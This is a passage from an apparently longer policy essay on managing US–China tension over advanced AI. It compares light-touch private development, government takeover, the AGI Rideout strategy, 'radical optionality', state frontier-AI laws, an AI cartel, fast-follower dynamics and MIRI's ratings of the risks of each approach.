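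Government ownership could even make it harder to reassure China, because China fears the American government most. *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a state project to end up ruling the world, since the company's own government can watch it and take it over. Nobody inside the country could watch or take over the government in the same way. The note still argues for a project led by several governments, because a company's owners have no legitimate claim to political power and its chief executive might become a dictator. That is a strong argument about who should hold such power, but a rival state would want some assurance that nobody would use it against them.

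Authority over developers therefore seems to be enough for an off-ramp, provided the government can see what they are doing and stop them quickly. The case for government ownership is stronger if an intelligence explosion would take weeks rather than years, because even a good emergency law might be too slow.

A government that starts with authority alone might still take over a developer in a crisis. Aschenbrenner and *AGI and World Government* both expect this if a private company comes close to superintelligence. Chinese officials would then see Washington seize the world's most powerful AI just when they feared it most. The United States could reduce this danger by telling China in advance when it would take over a developer and what limits would then apply to military use of the developer's models.

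## Managing the tension with several private developers

If authority over developers is enough to manage the tension, a government can let companies build advanced AI. Some people favour this because they expect AI to change the balance of power too slowly to cause a crisis. Others see real danger but think governments can prepare for it while companies keep building. A third argument is that no country could hold a decisive lead for long, because its rivals would soon copy whatever it built.

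Even some opponents of this approach see an advantage in it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they accept that a full military project would alarm China more than ordinary commercial development does. They think China might see no need to race or to sabotage anything if American AI looked like business as usual.

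### If AI changes the balance of power slowly

On the most relaxed view, governments need to do little beyond what they already do. New technologies usually take a long time to spread through an economy. American power stations were selling electricity in the 1880s, but factories made their biggest gains from it in the 1920s, after owners replaced large steam engines with many small motors and rearranged the work around them.

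Suppose AI will eventually raise a country's military strength by 50%, and its rival starts adopting the same AI a year later. If adoption takes ten years at a steady rate, the leading country is never more than about 4% ahead. The lead reaches about 22% if adoption takes two years, and 50% if it takes one. Two governments could probably bargain over a 4% shift. The rival would also still have its nuclear weapons, which Fearon expects to remain effective despite AI.

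Faster AI research would not automatically speed up military adoption, since armies would still have to buy equipment and retrain people. But AI could help with that work too, for example by writing software that connects new systems to old ones. Cyber operations hardly depend on adoption, so a state could use a new model against a foreign network on the day developers finished training it.

Nuclear deterrence also needs upkeep, and the faster AI improves, the less time a state has to adopt countermeasures. Even the most relaxed view therefore depends on defence ministries adopting them in time.

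A hands-off policy could also end abruptly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Participants who believed that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. If officials came to share that belief, they might abandon a hands-off policy within weeks, even if AI was still spreading slowly through the economy.

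### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Frelinger and Mueller think the United States should prepare for AGI whatever the pace of progress. During the Cold War, a state that could ride out a nuclear attack did not have to fire at the first warning. Their AGI Rideout strategy would put the United States in a similar position with AI. The country would make its AI industry hard to cripple and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they changed. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it.

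In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares protecting AI projects with two other ways to avert an attack on them. A state can threaten to retaliate, or it can reward its rival for holding back, perhaps by sharing technology. Threats work badly against covert sabotage because an attacker that can hide its identity may expect to escape punishment, though it would still have to get past good defences.

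If an attack ruined one company's models, the United States would still have other companies' models. This benefit of having several developers is smaller if they rent servers from the same cloud provider or buy chips from the same factories.

According to an anonymous online review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose two new government bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The reviewer objects that self-improving AI might leave too little time for either to be useful. This looks like the strategy's main weakness. A country could protect all its data centres and still fall hopelessly behind, and countermeasures would help only if they took less time to build than the adversary's new weapons.

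The reviewer also expects this protection to slow American developers. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a reason to accept some delay. Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal because companies are putting unpredictable agents into systems already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. In a survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Countries should therefore care about the benefits of AI after subtracting the harm from accidents.

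For example, suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. One adopts it two years before the other but loses 40 a year to accidents, while the late adopter loses 20. Eight years after the first country started, each has gained 480, and from then on the late adopter is ahead. This is encouraging for a country that loses the race to AGI, as long as the winner does not use those eight years to disarm it.

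### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI apply similar reasoning to regulation. They think governments should regulate lightly for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, and that a technology with so much military value will need some government oversight. They also assume that the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments must start before they know exactly what they need.

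The plan is radical because Winter and Bullock think governments should pay almost any price for measures that don't hold back innovation. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth the cost if it has a 5% chance of making such a large transition go better.

Much of the money would go on expertise. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much as the United States gives its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They want developers to report privately to the government on dangerous capabilities and security. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email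 every few months. Officials dropped it after Trump took office.

They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1.

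Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. But a government with excellent information but no power to halt a training run might have to ask Congress for that power during an intelligence explosion. Winter and Bullock favour conditional rules, which could partly solve this. Congress could pass a rule now that would take effect only if tests revealed a specified danger.

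Winter and Bullock don't expect companies to manage without the state. A group of developers might write better safety standards than any agency could, but it would have no legal authority over a company that ignored them. Their foreign policy plan is modest. They want the United States to exchange information about models with its close allies, and they consider a treaty banning frontier development unrealistic and unwise. If Washington later decided to negotiate with China anyway, it would at least have officials who understood the technology.

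### State laws on frontier developers

Three American states have already imposed duties on private developers. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI. New York followed with the RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois borrowed heavily from both for SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

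All three laws require large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents. California and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In all three states, the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains the main differences.

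| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For some employees | None in the act | Yes, with anonymous reporting inside large developers |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year for large developers, from 1 January 2028 |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be out of date. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it, though analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027. But according to Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. ZwillGen explains that California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, so a developer might not have to publish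 one for a model below the threshold, however capable it was. This supports Winter and Bullock's case for letting agencies update definitions.

The laws do very little to reduce international tension. They formally cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, including Chinese developers. But Illinois cannot send an auditor into a data centre in Beijing, and the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. None of the three laws limits how fast a company may develop AI or what the Pentagon may do with it.

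If an AI system attacked a Chinese network, a developer's report could help indirectly by giving American officials facts to pass on through the new incident channel. But the report might arrive too late. The usual deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and a crisis could develop within hours.

A federal law could require developers to notify the U.S. government much sooner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI. The president has already ordered classified benchmarking and created a "trusted partner" status through Executive Order 14409. But the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a complaint that nobody has set criteria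 for that status.

### A cartel of governments and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier work explains why AI is so hard to control by treaty, propose a different role for private developers, as members of an "AI cartel" with leading states. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they suggest that members agree on standards to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, perhaps through separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify.

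Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, help with the cost of compliance and keep non-members out of valuable markets. The proposal also addresses a fear among rivals. If China could tell which American AI systems were military, it would have less reason to treat every American model as a weapon.

But only governments could close those markets or make their armed forces buy marked systems. Governments might also cheat. For example, an army could run an ordinary civilian model on a secret network, where no foreign government would see what the model was doing.

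### If rivals catch up quickly

According to the fast-follower argument, AI might be decisive, but one country could not keep it to itself. A country that is behind can see which methods worked and skip many of the failed experiments. It can also distil the leader's models, hire people who know the leader's methods, or steal the models. Barnett and Scher think foreign governments would probably steal the best American models unless the US government helped companies improve their security.

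Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough chips can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see open models, even less powerful ones, as a way to gain influence over AI worldwide.

Copying can keep a lead from growing indefinitely. Suppose the leading country's AI improves by 10 points a month, while its rival's own research adds 6. Without copying, the gap grows by 4 points every month. If copying also closes a tenth of the gap each month, the gap stops growing when it reaches 40 points, which is four months of the leader's progress.

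A rival that expects to stay four months behind has much less reason to attack than one that expects to keep falling further behind. But even if copying holds the lead to a few months, the gap in capability can still be large. If AI research speeds up tenfold in both countries, the gap still settles at four months, but those months now amount to 400 points. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows toward 940 points.

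The leader can also make copying harder by keeping its best models for its own use, since outsiders cannot train on outputs they never see. Anyone who does copy a model still needs chips to run it. The United States has much more computing power than China, so even if both had the same model, the Americans could run far more copies of it.

Fast followers would also make any monopoly on AGI look fragile. That could tempt the monopolist to attack to preserve it, the kind of preventive attack that Burdette and Demelash thought more likely.

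The same spread gives dangerous tools to more people. Fearon worries that AGI could help small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or run campaigns that turn a society against itself. Barnett and Scher point out that threats of retaliation work poorly against suicidal terrorists, so somebody has to block each kind of attack. Supporters of "defensive acceleration", an idea from the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, hope to do this by developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Barnett and Scher doubt it can work everywhere, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to stop. Controls on suppliers, such as monitoring orders for synthetic DNA, could help, but governments would have to impose them.

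Agreements would also become harder because, as methods spread and algorithms improve, a treaty between Washington and Beijing would leave out more and more countries and companies that could do the same work.

Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND argued in *AI and Geopolitics* (2023) that AI lacks the chokepoints that help governments stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments should therefore concentrate on resilience. They seem to have underrated control over hardware, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But their argument applies well to open-weight models. The United States and China might both want to keep some of those models from spreading, and they could find this easier to agree on than a limit on their own research.

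### MIRI's comparison with the alternatives

Barnett and Scher compare today's light-touch approach with three others. The first is a national project, in which the US government races to control AI development worldwide. The second, the threat of sabotage, closely resembles MAIM. The third, which they prefer, is a coordinated halt. Countries would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it. They rate the risks as follows.

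| Approach | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On the risk of war alone, these ratings rank several lightly regulated companies above both a national project and sabotage. Barnett and Scher reject the light-touch approach mainly because of the other dangers and because they doubt it can last. They find it hard to imagine governments staying out once AI can help design new weapons.

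Barnett and Scher see three ways the light-touch approach might end well. The United States might use its companies' lead to make other countries accept limits on AI, although this would carry much the same risk of war as a national project. American companies might invent defences good enough to make hostile AI harmless. Or the United States and China might watch each other's projects closely and develop AI slowly. In all three cases, AI would also have to be fairly easy to control, which Barnett and Scher think unlikely.

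Their ratings depend heavily on that belief. Someone who expected developers to keep control of superintelligence would give the light-touch approach a much better score in the first column and have less reason to accept a halt that might last for decades. The low risk of war they assign to a halt also looks optimistic, because the draft treaty that Scher later wrote with other MIRI researchers allows members to use force, as a last resort, against a country that cheats.

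With both radical optionality and an off switch, governments build capacity before they decide whether to use it. Winter and Bullock mostly want information and expertise, which the United States could acquire by itself, but Barnett and Scher want the ability to stop AI development everywhere, which would require China's cooperation.

### What governments would still have to decide

Under each decentralised plan, companies do a large share of the work, but governments still have to make at least one decision that companies could not make for them.

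| Plan | What companies would do | What a government would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Little special action | Develop and sell AI much as they do now | How to keep nuclear forces safe from a first strike |
| AGI Rideout | Protect and duplicate their data centres | Which countermeasures to build, and how to answer an attack |
| Radical optionality | Report on their models and admit auditors | When to impose stronger rules on every developer |
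| AI cartel | Build systems to common standards | Whether the armed forces must follow the standards too |
| Fast followers | Choose which models to publish, within the law | How much copying by rivals to tolerate |

The last decision may be the most awkward for Washington. If copying makes China feel safer, the American government could tolerate some of it to preserve stability, but it currently treats large-scale distillation as an offence against American companies, which have obvious reasons to agree. The companies can defend their models against copying or give them away, but they cannot promise China that Washington will keep supplying chips or leave Chinese developers off its blacklists.

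The United States could begin most of this without consulting China, which makes it easier to start than a treaty. But none of the plans would reassure China much if it expected Washington to take over the companies once their AI became powerful enough. Some preparations, such as moving chips into hardened buildings, could also alarm Chinese officials, and only the US government could tell them what its armed forces intended.
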